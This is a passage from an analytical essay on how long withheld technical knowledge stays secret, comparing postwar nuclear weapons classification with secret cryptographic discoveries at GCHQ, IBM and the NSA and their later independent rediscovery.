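But Stalin already had most of that bit. His spies had been reporting for years that the Americans believed in the bomb, and in the summer of 1945 they told Beria that a test was due in July, with an expected force of 5,000 tons of TNT. President Truman mentioned a new weapon of unusual power to Stalin at Potsdam that month. It took Hiroshima to produce a crash programme, which began within two weeks. The explosion was larger than the spies had predicted, and it had destroyed a city. It also showed Stalin that the Americans would use the bomb, so it raised V as well as p, and we can't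 tell from one case which mattered more.

The hydrogen bomb, which gets most of its force from fusing light nuclei, is a second case. In 1948 Fuchs passed on American ideas for one, which turned out to be misleading, and the Soviets set up two groups to study such a bomb. In the summer of 1949 Soviet physicists concluded that a hydrogen bomb was probably possible and recommended going ahead, but Beria did nothing. At the start of February 1950 newspapers carried Truman's announcement that the United States would build one. Stalin signed the orders for a Soviet hydrogen bomb before the end of the month, although the Americans had not yet shown that theirs would work.

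## How long nuclear classification held after 1945

When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, American law had restricted nearly all information about atomic energy for three years. Soviet spies had copied the most valuable documents before the law existed, so the Soviet test is a poor measure of how well the law worked. Better evidence comes from Britain, which lost access to American work in 1946, and from outsiders who tried to work out the secrets themselves.

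### Information that began as secret

Physicists chose which papers to withhold in 1940, and Breit's committee couldn't punish anyone who ignored it. From 1943 the Office of Censorship also asked American periodicals not to mention "atom smashing" and related subjects, but compliance was entirely voluntary, according to Wellerstein (2012) in *A tale of openness and secrecy*. Secrecy was compulsory only inside the Manhattan Project, where, according to *Security Classification of Information*, all atomic information counted as secret until someone decided otherwise.

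Congress extended that rule to the whole country after first considering a milder one. Senator Brien McMahon's bill, introduced in December 1945, would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information. Legislators found it hard to draw a line between the two, and early in 1946 they learned of Soviet atomic spying in the United States and Canada. In April the committee added what *Liminal 1946* (2013), a post on Wellerstein's blog Restricted Data, calls a "draconian secrecy provision". President Truman signed the bill on 1 August.

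Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* defines "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, except data that the new Atomic Energy Commission had decided it could safely release. Data that fit this definition was restricted from the moment it was created, even if nobody had marked it secret. A physicist who sketched a bomb at home would have created restricted data, and he might have lacked the clearance to keep it. He could break the law by telling someone about the idea, though not by having it. The penalty was up to ten years in prison if he had reason to believe that the data would help a foreign nation, and it could be death if he intended to injure the United States.

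Congress may not have meant the law to bind people who had never worked for the government. Wellerstein finds it vague on this point, while *Security Classification of Information* treats private work as plainly covered. Officials mostly avoided the question by making polite requests. In March 1950 the Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb by Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos. The magazine agreed and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In *Secrets*, a review of Wellerstein's later book, the physicist Jeremy Bernstein says that Bethe was scrupulous about secrets, but that the Commission thought it revealing for someone like him to write on the subject at all.

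Congress soon gave up much of the secrecy about reactors. The 1946 Act rested on the assumption that helping a country build reactors also helped it build bombs. By 1954 American industry wanted to build power stations, and President Eisenhower wanted to share the technology with friendly countries. Congress accepted the risk and passed a new Act that relied on safeguards to stop countries from diverting material to weapons. The Act also let the Commission release data that posed no "undue risk", an easier test than the 1946 requirement that release not adversely affect national security at all. Weapon design stayed restricted, and the government still applies the law to private work. In 2001 the Secretary of Energy classified some private research on enriching uranium with lasers.

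### The forecasts of 1945

Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime research, told the Secretary of War in September 1944 that any country with good scientists and industry could catch up in three or four years. General Groves talked of as many as twenty years. The project scientists who founded what became the Federation of American Scientists said there was "no secret to be kept". In Wellerstein's account, they thought secrecy would at best slow another country slightly and would seriously harm American science.

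The Soviet test came four years and a month after the first American one. Bush and Conant's forecast was almost exactly right, but they had not assumed that the Soviets would have thousands of pages of stolen documents. If spying saved the Soviets one to two years, they would have needed five or six years without it, which is still much closer to Bush and Conant's forecast than to Groves's.

The date doesn't show whether the scientists were right about secrecy, though. The Soviets had already obtained the main secrets, and they spent much of the four years finding uranium and making plutonium. Groves based his forecast partly on his control of the world's uranium, and it seems to have failed more because the Soviets found ore than because they learned how a bomb worked.

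### When five countries tested their bombs

The table lists each country's first test of a fission bomb and of a two-stage hydrogen bomb, the type all five countries eventually built. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a different type of bomb that got part of its energy from fusion. Counting that test would put the Soviets less than a year behind the Americans.

| Country | First fission test | Time after the US | First hydrogen bomb test | Time after the US | Time between the country's two tests |
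|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | – | November 1952 | – | 7 years 4 months |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | 4 years 1 month | November 1955 | 3 years | 6 years 3 months |
| Britain | October 1952 | 7 years 3 months | November 1957 | 5 years | 5 years 1 month |
| France | February 1960 | 14 years 7 months | August 1968 | 15 years 9 months | 8 years 6 months |
| China | October 1964 | 19 years 3 months | June 1967 | 14 years 7 months | 2 years 8 months |

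France and China show that these gaps don't measure how long secrecy delayed a program. American law withheld the design of the hydrogen bomb from both countries, but China went from a fission bomb to a hydrogen bomb in less than three years, while France took more than eight. China finished first even though it got its fission bomb more than four years after France, so American secrecy can't be the only reason France took so long.

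Most of the long gaps in the fission column come from late starts. France did not commit to building a weapon until the 1950s. China's Communist government took power only in 1949, and it received Soviet help with its nuclear programme for several years before losing it. Unpublished research was therefore not holding either country back in 1946.

### Britain after 1946

Britain comes closest to a test of the Act, because its scientists had worked at Los Alamos and the country then lost access on a known date. Roosevelt and Churchill had privately agreed to continue cooperating after the war.

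The 1946 Act gave those promises no legal standing. It recognised only treaties approved by the Senate and agreements that Congress approved after the Act became law. It also barred any exchange with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that international safeguards were working. Its penalties for giving restricted data to "any foreign nation" made no exception for allies. The encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes a substantial rift with Britain as a result. Canada, which had also contributed people and technology, lost its access too.

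Britain decided in January 1947 to build an atomic bomb and tested one in October 1952. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi say Britain started by trying to copy the bomb the Americans had tested in July 1945. This took longer than the whole Manhattan Project, and the resulting bomb differed considerably from the original.

The British had learned much more about the bomb itself than about making plutonium, because the Americans had kept them out of the plutonium plants during the war. Windscale produced its first plutonium early in 1952, about half a year before the test, so the bomb's designers had years to spare. If the Act delayed Britain, it probably did so by withholding what the Americans knew about running large reactors and extracting plutonium.

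The American Army took over the bomb project in the summer of 1942 and tested a bomb three years later. If American plans had let Britain work at the same pace from January 1947, it would have tested in early 1950, two years and nine months sooner than it did. That is a rough upper limit, because Britain had far less money and staff than the Manhattan Project. A reasonable guess is that full access would have saved Britain a year.

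Continued American sharing could also have delayed the British bomb, because ministers might have relied on American bombs and put off building their own. The cutoff gave them a good reason not to depend on an ally.

Congress relaxed the ban in October 1951 with *Public Law 235*. The President could now approve sending other countries restricted data on refining uranium, on reactors and on producing fissionable material, if the National Security Council first recommended it in writing. Britain had lacked this information, but both Windscale reactors were already running.

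### What outsiders worked out for themselves

American officials and private citizens tested the secrecy of bomb design more directly, by seeing what people could work out without access to classified information. The table compares the three best-known cases.

| | Pennsylvania physicists' book | Nth Country Experiment | *The Progressive* article |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Nine physicists and other scientists, none expert in the subject | Three recent PhDs in physics | One activist, Howard Morland |
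| Time | A few months from autumn 1945 | Three years from spring 1964, part-time | Some months before publication in 1979 |
| Method | Seminars on prewar papers and the Smyth Report | Open literature and the laboratory's computers | Readily available information |
| Subject | Fission bombs and reactors | A fission bomb | The hydrogen bomb |
| Official verdict | The passage on bomb design had to go | A workable design | Restricted data, until the government dropped its case |

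A group of physicists at the University of Pennsylvania set out to show that secrecy was futile. They had worked on radar during the war, so they had no atomic secrets to protect. By early 1946 they had a manuscript with a simplified description of the implosion method, which the Smyth Report had deliberately omitted. Their publisher grew nervous, and they agreed to let the War Department look at the book.

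Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, saw at once that asking the authors to delete particular sentences would tell them which of their guesses were right. He advised the War Department to say only that the book did not draw on the project's work. His advice was sensible, but Groves insisted on cutting the section. An official went to Philadelphia and alleged that the authors had seen secret reports, because they knew how fast the Americans were making plutonium and used the word "implosion". They had read the production rate in *The New York Times*, which had quoted Niels Bohr, and "implosion" was in the dictionary.

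They agreed to cut the section, and the shortened book came out in late 1948 to almost no notice. The cut probably delayed no country. The Soviets had a description of the method from Klaus Fuchs, and the British had helped to develop it. American officials then declassified the idea in 1951 so that prosecutors could use it as evidence against Julius and Ethel Rosenberg. France, the next country to test a bomb, did so nine years later. One of the graduate students had his part in the book held against him at a security hearing.

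The one serious objection to the experiment came from William Parsons, who had armed the Hiroshima bomb in flight. He thought the authors could have tried out their ideas on former Los Alamos physicists and judged from their reactions which ideas were correct. He had no proof, but this would have been easy to do without anyone intending to leak a secret, and it would have made the book a poor test of what published papers could reveal.

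In the 1960s, managers at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory wanted to know whether a country with few resources could design a bomb from public information. The National Security Archive (2025) recounts from declassified reports that they first chose two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, and that Robert Selden joined in 1965. The three could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, because a facial expression might have given them a hint. The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took three years and about three person-years of effort.

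The designers chose the harder of the two kinds of fission bomb, partly because it was a more interesting problem, and said they could have finished the simpler kind much sooner. Two reviewers at the laboratory noted that a government in a hurry might care less about how interesting the problem was. Only after their final briefing did the designers learn that their bomb would have worked. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of about the same order as Hiroshima's.

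The three physicists worked only part-time, but they had a good deal of help that a bomb designer in 1945 did not. They knew that a bomb could work, and they could read twenty years of new literature on explosives, shock waves and reactors. Frank put them in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded. Nobody built their bomb, so the claim that it would have worked depends on the judgement of experienced designers.

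The *Progressive* case is the only one in which the government sued someone who refused to cooperate over restricted data. In 1979 Morland wrote an article for the magazine in which he claimed to explain the hydrogen bomb. The Department of Energy, which had inherited the Commission's powers, obtained an injunction against publication. Wellerstein says that the appeal judges were sceptical of the idea that a man could assemble a secret from available information. They never ruled, because essentially the same material appeared elsewhere and the government dropped the case. By going to court, the government had also told every reader that Morland's article was worth suppressing, which Bradbury had warned about 33 years earlier.

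By then all five countries in the table had hydrogen bombs, the last of them for more than ten years. The secret had stayed out of print for nearly three decades, but all four rivals had found it anyway. Secrecy may have held back a sixth country, but a country without a fission bomb would have had no immediate use for the article, because a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off.

### Fusion power and centrifuges

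Controlled fusion, the attempt to get useful power from the reaction that drives a hydrogen bomb, was secret in the United States until 1958. Bernstein spent the summer of 1957 at Los Alamos and needed his security clearance to attend a seminar on it. Little more than a year later, American, British and Soviet scientists presented their programmes at a conference in Geneva, and their work turned out to be similar. Bernstein thinks the Americans had more to learn from the Russians than the other way round.

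The Americans had been protecting fusion ideas that the Soviets had mostly found already, while doing without some Soviet ideas that might have helped them. Kurchatov had described some of the Soviet research in a public lecture in England in 1956. Secrecy probably didn't delay the Soviets in reaching fusion power, because no country has a fusion power station even today.

Secrecy became an issue again in 1969, when the physicist Keith Brueckner, then working with a private company, applied for patents on using lasers to produce fusion and learned that the government considered his ideas secret. Researchers in the hydrogen bomb programme had already come up with them, but because that work was classified, he could argue that his invention was independent and perhaps came first. The two sides eventually compromised. Classification had not stopped an outsider from having the ideas, but it had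 made it hard to establish whose they were.

The gas centrifuge was more important militarily. It separates uranium isotopes by spinning a uranium gas at very high speed, and a small plant can make material for bombs. American, British and Soviet teams considered centrifuges during the war but abandoned them for other methods.

Ord, drawing on a 2012 history by the physicist R. Scott Kemp, says that soon after the war small teams built working gas centrifuges that were about fifty times as efficient as the alternatives. The necessary improvements were fairly minor and used existing engineering. The wartime American and Soviet teams had failed mainly because they settled on a basic design too early and then only adjusted it. If Kemp is right, the main obstacle was a habit of thought, and stealing another team's plans would not have helped because none of the wartime teams had a good design.

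The successful centrifuge design came from the Soviet Union. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war, started work there in the summer of 1946 with an old Russian machine and some outdated literature. Bernstein says Zippe had never seen a centrifuge before. The Soviets released him in 1956. At a meeting in the Netherlands the next year, he saw that his machine was far better than anything on show, and he went to work for the western centrifuge industry.

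The American government classified centrifuge research around 1960. Later in the decade the Atomic Energy Commission asked four companies to stop work that it had earlier permitted, and all four complied. But the Soviets already had the centrifuge, and Zippe had brought the design to western Europe from memory. Iran's centrifuges are modified versions of his design. American secrecy may still have slowed countries that had no access to Zippe or his employers. Kemp's evidence suggests, though, that a small team could develop a good centrifuge on its own, and Zippe's had taken ten years at most. Any delay also has to be weighed against the loss of the four companies' research.

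### Skill that documents don't carry

Zippe's case suggests that technology spreads better through people than through documents. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's distinction between tacit knowledge and explicit knowledge, which people can record in documents as words or symbols.

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that bomb designers depend on tacit knowledge. They say that if every designer retired without training a successor, a later generation would have to reinvent the bomb to some extent, even if it had the old reports. In a newspaper article, they compare designing a bomb to riding a bicycle, which nobody learns from written instructions.

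"Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons", a 1995 paper by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, begins its historical argument at Los Alamos. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. The Soviets had a detailed description of the bomb and excellent physicists, but still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Iraq bought much of its equipment abroad before 1991 and needed time to learn to operate it. American designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that even computer programs of up to a million lines had not replaced human judgement, and that only a few dozen fully experienced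 designers remained in the country.

The Soviet example is weaker evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge than it looks. Kurchatov's project had the design by 1945 but no plutonium until 1949, so it would have taken about four years even if copying the bomb had been trivial. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge the enormous effort that plutonium required, but they don't separate that delay from the difficulty of copying the design. Some of the remaining difficulty was not really tacit knowledge either, because engineers could have written down what they had to learn. Michael Gordin, quoted by Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues (2023) in *Roundtable Review 15-11*, points out that Soviet solder, washers and epoxies differed from American ones. Engineers therefore had to measure their properties again even when they had the full American details.

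Britain also fits the argument poorly. Some of its designers had worked at Los Alamos and brought home skills that the Soviets could not steal, yet Britain took longer than the Soviet Union to build a bomb. This is probably because those skills mattered less than materials, money and urgency, and because the British, who had never worked in an American plutonium plant, had learned the wrong ones.

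Three beginners in the Livermore experiment produced a good design from books, but they produced only a design, so the result is weaker evidence against MacKenzie and Spinardi than it first seems. James Frank himself warned against thinking that a country could receive the secret of the bomb on a few sheets of paper, and thought that understanding was much harder to transfer than blueprints. The design took three person-years, while the experiment's own estimates for making the plutonium were a facility costing about $60 million, several hundred employees and some $10 million a year. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, also lists enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants and an organisation able to run a large construction project among the things a country needs.

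MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that a group willing to take shortcuts might build a crude bomb fairly quickly, as they think South Africa did to some extent. Their argument is therefore stronger for advanced weapons than for a first bomb.

The two kinds of evidence are broadly compatible. The reconstructions suggest that K, the time until a rival finds a withheld design anyway, is at most a few years for a basic fission bomb. The need for skill and material lengthens s, the time before the rival can use the design. If K is three years and the rival needs five years to make its plutonium, withholding the design causes no delay.

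The result is different for facts that a rival can learn only from the material itself, such as the unsuitability of reactor plutonium for a gun-type bomb, because the rival can't discover them while it waits for the plutonium.

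## Secret cryptography and its independent discovery

Cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, gives better evidence of how long a secret lasts than the bomb does, because it is mostly mathematics. Someone who rediscovers a secret method can test it with a pencil or a computer, and an academic will usually publish it. If an intelligence agency later admits that it found the method first, the time between the two discoveries is a direct measurement of K, the time until somebody else gets a withheld result anyway.

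Agencies rarely acknowledge secret cryptographic discoveries that others later made independently. The known cases come from Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), which makes and breaks codes for the British government; the National Security Agency (NSA), its American counterpart; and IBM, which designed an American encryption standard with advice from the NSA.

### Public keys, block ciphers and hash functions

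Encryption scrambles a message with a key. Until the 1970s, the sender and receiver both needed the same secret key, which somebody had to deliver safely beforehand. An army can use couriers, but this is harder for two companies that have never dealt with each other. In public-key encryption, the receiver makes a pair of keys and publishes one. Anybody can encrypt a message to her with the published key, but only the key she keeps secret will decrypt it.

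A block cipher uses a single shared key. It cuts the message into fixed-size blocks and scrambles each one by repeating the same steps several times. Each repetition is called a round.

A hash function turns a message of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a digest, which people use to identify the message. Altering the message should change the digest. The function fails if someone can find a collision, two messages with the same digest, because they could then get a signature on one and attach it to the other.

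### Public-key encryption at GCHQ

James Ellis of GCHQ had assumed that two people communicating in secret must share a key. Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret* traces his change of mind in 1969 to a secret Bell Labs paper from the 1940s, which described how the receiver of a telephone call could add noise to the line and then subtract it. Because the receiver added the noise himself, he didn't need to agree on anything with the caller beforehand. In January 1970 Ellis wrote a report showing that what he called "non-secret encryption" was possible in principle, but he had no practical method. His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973. In 1974 another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line.

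Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the same idea in November 1976, along with a method for agreeing on a key that closely resembled Williamson's. The mathematician Susan Landau, in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, says they suggested several ways to encrypt messages with public keys but found none that worked. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT announced a working method in April 1977. Now known as RSA, after their initials, it is essentially Cocks's method.

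A example with small numbers shows the method GCHQ had kept secret. The receiver picks two prime numbers, say 3 and 11, and multiplies them to get 33. She also subtracts one from each and multiplies the results, which gives 2 × 10 = 20. She chooses a number that shares no factor with 20, such as 3, and finds a number that gives a remainder of 1 when it is multiplied by 3 and the product is divided by 20. That number is 7, since 3 × 7 = 21. She publishes 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret.

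To send the letter H, the eighth in the alphabet, the sender works out 8³ = 512, divides it by 33, and sends the remainder, 17. The receiver raises 17 to the seventh power, which is 410,338,673, and divides that by 33. The remainder is 8, so the letter is H.

An eavesdropper knows 33, 3 and 17. To find the 7 he needs the 20, which he can get only by splitting 33 into its two primes. Splitting 33 is easy, but Landau describes a system using primes of about fifty digits. A computer of the early 1980s could check within fifteen seconds whether a fifty-digit number was prime, but factoring the hundred-digit product of two such primes was practically impossible.

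The secret was therefore short enough to write on one page. Multiplying numbers is much easier than factoring their product, and a code can exploit the difference. Discovering this took no special equipment, and outsiders knew what to look for once Diffie and Hellman had published the general idea.

Researchers outside GCHQ also found a working method faster. Cocks made Ellis's idea practical after three years and ten months, while the MIT group needed five months from Diffie and Hellman's paper, or somewhat longer if counted from the conference earlier in 1976 where the two had outlined the idea. The outsiders had a slight advantage, because mathematicians had found fast tests for prime numbers in the meantime. But GCHQ could only give the problem to people with security clearance, whereas anyone who read the journal could try it.

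GCHQ also made little use of what it had. In *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, the security writer Schneier says that the British did not see their method as a solution to the problem of delivering keys, and never thought of digital signatures, which let the holder of a private key prove that a message came from them. In December 1977 Ellis wrote that people were only now considering applications of non-secret encryption, and that many of them feared impostors would make it unusable. Digital signatures are the standard defence against impostors. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman published a method for making them two months later, in a paper with "digital signatures" in its title.

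GCHQ did not officially disclose the work until 1997, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. That December it began publishing six papers, written between 1970 and 1987, on the internet. The security researcher Ross Anderson questioned the story, according to a note on a repost of Singh (1999), *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography*. The dates do depend on documents that GCHQ itself chose and released. But Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie, who had the most to lose, accepted that the British had invented the idea in parallel. GCHQ has since released two of Ellis's original reports from 1970, according to The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography*.

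### Differential cryptanalysis and the Data Encryption Standard

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to encrypt messages between cash machines and its central computer. IBM's answer became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a block cipher that the American government adopted in 1977. The government published the whole algorithm, but IBM did not explain its design choices. Coppersmith (1994), who had been on the design team, explained them in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. The team knew by 1974 about a powerful attack on block ciphers. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept its reasons secret, because explaining how DES resisted the attack would have revealed it and weakened the American advantage over other countries in cryptography.

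Outsiders call the attack differential cryptanalysis. DES encrypts 64-bit blocks in 16 rounds with a 56-bit key. Each round combines part of the message with part of the key using XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. The result goes into eight lookup tables called S-boxes, each of which turns six bits into four. Because the key affects the input to every S-box, an attacker without the key soon loses track of a single message as it passes through the rounds.

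The attacker instead follows the difference between two messages. Suppose the six bits headed for one table are 110110 in the first message and 000010 in the second, a difference of 110100. If the key bits are 101101, combining them with the message bits gives the table 011011 and 101111. These still differ by 110100, as they would with any other key, so the attacker knows how the table's two inputs differ without knowing the key.

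Next the attacker needs to predict how the outputs will differ. There are 32 pairs of inputs with any given difference, and 16 possible output differences, so if the table had no pattern, each output difference would occur about twice. In Coppersmith's example from the first table of DES, the input difference 110100 leads to the output difference 0010 for eight of the 32 pairs, so an attacker who predicts 0010 is right a quarter of the time. He can chain such predictions from round to round, and when the final outputs differ as he predicted, he can work backwards to parts of the key.

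IBM's designers made that chain of predictions as unlikely to succeed as they could. They let each output difference occur for at most eight of the 32 pairs, or one in four, and arranged the wiring to spread a difference to at least 1.6 tables per round on average. An attack that has to predict 12 rounds therefore involves about 19 tables. If the tables behave independently, the attack succeeds for a given pair of messages at most (1/4)¹⁹ of the time, or about once in 275 billion.

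Outsiders found the method in the late 1980s while attacking a different cipher. Bert den Boer used some of the ideas in 1988 to break a four-round version of FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began working on the method that year at the Weizmann Institute in Israel. In 1989 Shamir demonstrated at a conference that he could break an eight-round version of DES, but did not say how. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990 in an attack on eight-round FEAL, and several papers by Biham and Shamir soon followed.

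*Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1990) describes an attack that could break eight rounds of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. It could break up to 15 rounds faster than trying every key, but not the full 16. Even their later attack on all 16 rounds required the attacker to choose about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ messages and get the target's machine to encrypt them. In the introduction to their book, *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, they write that shortly before the book went to the publisher, Coppersmith told them IBM had known about the technique since 1974.

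IBM's claim is easier to check than GCHQ's because the DES S-boxes had been in print since the 1970s. They resist differential cryptanalysis much better than random tables would, which would be a remarkable coincidence if the designers had not known about the attack. It is less clear whether the NSA already knew the technique or learned it from IBM.

The design of DES probably helped to keep the secret. DES was the obvious cipher for an academic to study, and anyone who tried tracking differences through it would have lost track of them after a few rounds. FEAL, whose designers did not know about the attack, was a much more encouraging target. The secret was also easier to keep than the fission results had been in 1939, because in 1974 it belonged to a small team at one company.

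IBM's silence led many people to suspect, wrongly, that the government had hidden a weakness in the tables so that the NSA could read DES messages. Some researchers worked out several of the design rules by studying the tables, but they did not see what the rules were for.

### The correction to SHA

The NSA designed the Secure Hash Algorithm (SHA), which the American government published as a standard in 1993. In 1995 the government replaced it with a version that differed only by a one-bit shift in the step that spreads the message through the calculation. The NSA said the change fixed a flaw but did not say what the flaw was.

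In 1998 two French cryptographers, Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux, published a method for finding collisions in the original version of the Secure Hash Algorithm. It took about 2⁶¹ steps, while hashing messages at random until two matched would take about 2⁸⁰, or half a million times as many. Their method did not work on the revised version, so the NSA had evidently known about this flaw or a closely related one.

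### How long each secret lasted

| Result | Found in secret | Found openly | Interval | Evidence for the earlier date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key encryption | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 6 years 10 months | GCHQ's own papers |
| Encryption that relies on factoring | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 5 months | GCHQ's own papers |
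| Agreeing on a key over an open line | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 2 to 3 years | GCHQ's own papers |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Murphy, and Biham and Shamir, 1990 | About 16 years | A designer's account and the published S-boxes |
| The flaw in SHA | NSA, by 1995 | Chabaud and Joux, 1998 | About 3 years | The revised standard |

The intervals for differential cryptanalysis and SHA are minimums, because IBM and the NSA may have made their discoveries before the dates given. The end dates are uncertain too. Biham and Shamir were already using differential cryptanalysis in 1988, so counting from discovery to discovery would give 14 years instead of 16.

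The number of people looking explains part of the variation. Until the mid-1970s, governments employed almost everyone who worked on codes. According to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), the open field still had only a few dozen researchers in 1982, who together published fewer than 100 papers a year. By the time the government revised SHA, the field was far larger and had its own conferences and journals.

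Commercial demand brought people into the field and determined what they worked on. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) reports that American banks were moving about $400 billion a day by computer, and that American exports of encryption devices more than doubled in value between 1978 and 1979. Businesses needed to exchange keys with strangers, the problem that public-key encryption solves. They had much less reason to pay for a general theory of how block ciphers fail, particularly while the government was telling them DES was safe.

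Published clues mattered most for SHA. The government had published two versions of the algorithm, identical except for one operation, and had announced that the first was flawed, which showed cryptographers where to look. Soviet readers had found a similar clue by comparing two editions of the Smyth Report. Chabaud and Joux could also start from differential methods, which had been public for eight years. The S-boxes of DES were also a clue, but readers had nothing to compare them with.

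Five intervals are too few to separate these causes, especially since three come from the same agency working on the same problem. Luck may also partly explain how long differential cryptanalysis stayed secret. If NTT had published a weak cipher in 1980, the secret might have lasted only half as long.

### Secrets that nobody can count

The table includes a secret only if an outsider rediscovered it and the people who had kept it later said so or left proof. It omits results that no outsider has found, which have the longest intervals. The five intervals in the table have a median of about three and a half years. If the same agencies made five more discoveries in the 1970s that are still secret (the number is invented), the median of all ten intervals would be more than 16 years.

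There are hints that such secrets exist. *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, a standard textbook, says that Shamir responded to Coppersmith's disclosure by challenging him to say that he had since found no stronger attack on DES. Coppersmith chose not to answer. Schneier says it is still unknown whether the NSA had public-key encryption before the British told the agency about it or academics published it. According to an internal history that the NSA declassified in 2009, the agency regarded Diffie and Hellman's technique as classified when it appeared, which suggests that the NSA already knew of it.

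The table is also biased in the other direction. It leaves out every case in which secrecy gained no time, because the agency has nothing to announce when academics find something first. GCHQ did admit, however, that it had not invented two later public-key systems, knapsack encryption and ElGamal, before academics published them.

### From academics to a rival state

These intervals don't measure how long secrecy delayed a rival state. Soviet cryptographers may have discovered differential cryptanalysis in 1970 or in 1985, and they would have kept it secret too. They could read about it in 1990, so IBM's silence can have kept it from them for at most about sixteen years. A spy could also have revealed it to them sooner, and two NSA cryptologists had defected to the Soviet Union in 1960.

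Keeping public-key encryption secret probably delayed rival programs hardly at all. Governments can deliver their keys by courier, and GCHQ, which had the method from 1973, was still only considering applications at the end of 1977. A rival agency that had read Ellis's report in 1970 would probably not have used it either.

The case for secrecy is stronger for differential cryptanalysis, because anyone designing a block cipher needs to know about the attack from the start. NTT's engineers were competent and still produced a cipher that was vulnerable to it. If a foreign government made the same mistake in the 1970s or 1980s, the NSA could have read its messages for years, since governments often keep encryption machines in service for decades. Whether any government made this mistake is secret. But the secrecy also harmed companies that bought or designed weak ciphers in the meantime, and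 American users who distrusted a sound standard because nobody would explain it.

### The letter of 1977 and the secrecy orders

The NSA could keep its own discoveries secret, but it had no clear power over people who had never worked for it. In 1975 it claimed that only it could fund research in cryptography. Lawyers at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of American basic research, found no basis for this claim. But in 1977 an NSF official agreed to send research proposals on cryptography to the NSA for comment, on condition that the NSA explain any objections.

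That summer Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which was about to hold a symposium on cryptography at Cornell University. He warned that the speakers and the institute could face prosecution under arms export law. Meyer gave only his home address, but a reporter soon found he worked for the NSA. The agency said he had acted on his own, and a Senate committee agreed.

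His legal argument had some basis. The regulations counted encryption devices as munitions and covered technical data about them. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) explains that officials had applied the rule about sharing such data with foreigners to talks at open meetings in the United States. A deliberate violation could mean two years in prison and a fine of up to $100,000.

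Rivest stopped mailing copies of the RSA paper because MIT's lawyers advised him to. Stanford's lawyers told a graduate student that the university might not pay for his defence, so his supervisor gave his talk. But the symposium went ahead, nobody prosecuted the speakers, and Rivest resumed his mailing. *Scientific American* had already described RSA to general readers in August. In May 1978 the Justice Department concluded in an internal memorandum that it was unconstitutional to use the export rules to stop private researchers from publishing ideas about cryptography.

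The government had stronger legal authority over patent applications. In October 1977 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, applied through a foundation for a patent on an encryption device. Six months later the Patent Office ordered him to keep the principles secret, under penalty of two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The office did not say why, for how long, or whether he could appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler they hoped to sell. After protests and much press coverage, the government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' order in October.

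These two orders were unusual mainly because they became public. The NSA had sponsored 260 secrecy orders and had cancelled 62 in a single year, according to a 1987 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, posted by the National Security Archive. The orders could suppress a device but not a mathematical paper, because a paper can't be patented.

### Inman's case for restraint

Admiral Bobby Inman, the director of the NSA, publicly described the agency's concerns in March 1979. Foreign governments might adopt published codes that the NSA could not break, or learn from a paper that their existing codes were weak and change them. Academics might also expose a weakness in American codes, even by accident. Wallerstein adds that some American encryption equipment still in use in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War, and that the NSA was designing codes to last until 2030.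 A published attack could shorten the life of machines that would take years to replace.

Differential cryptanalysis, which was still secret when Inman spoke, would have been a very good example for him. Every foreign cipher bureau would have learned what to check from a 1979 paper on it. But he could hardly use it, and this was a general problem for the NSA in arguing for restraint, because it couldn't show academics the evidence without revealing what it wanted to protect.

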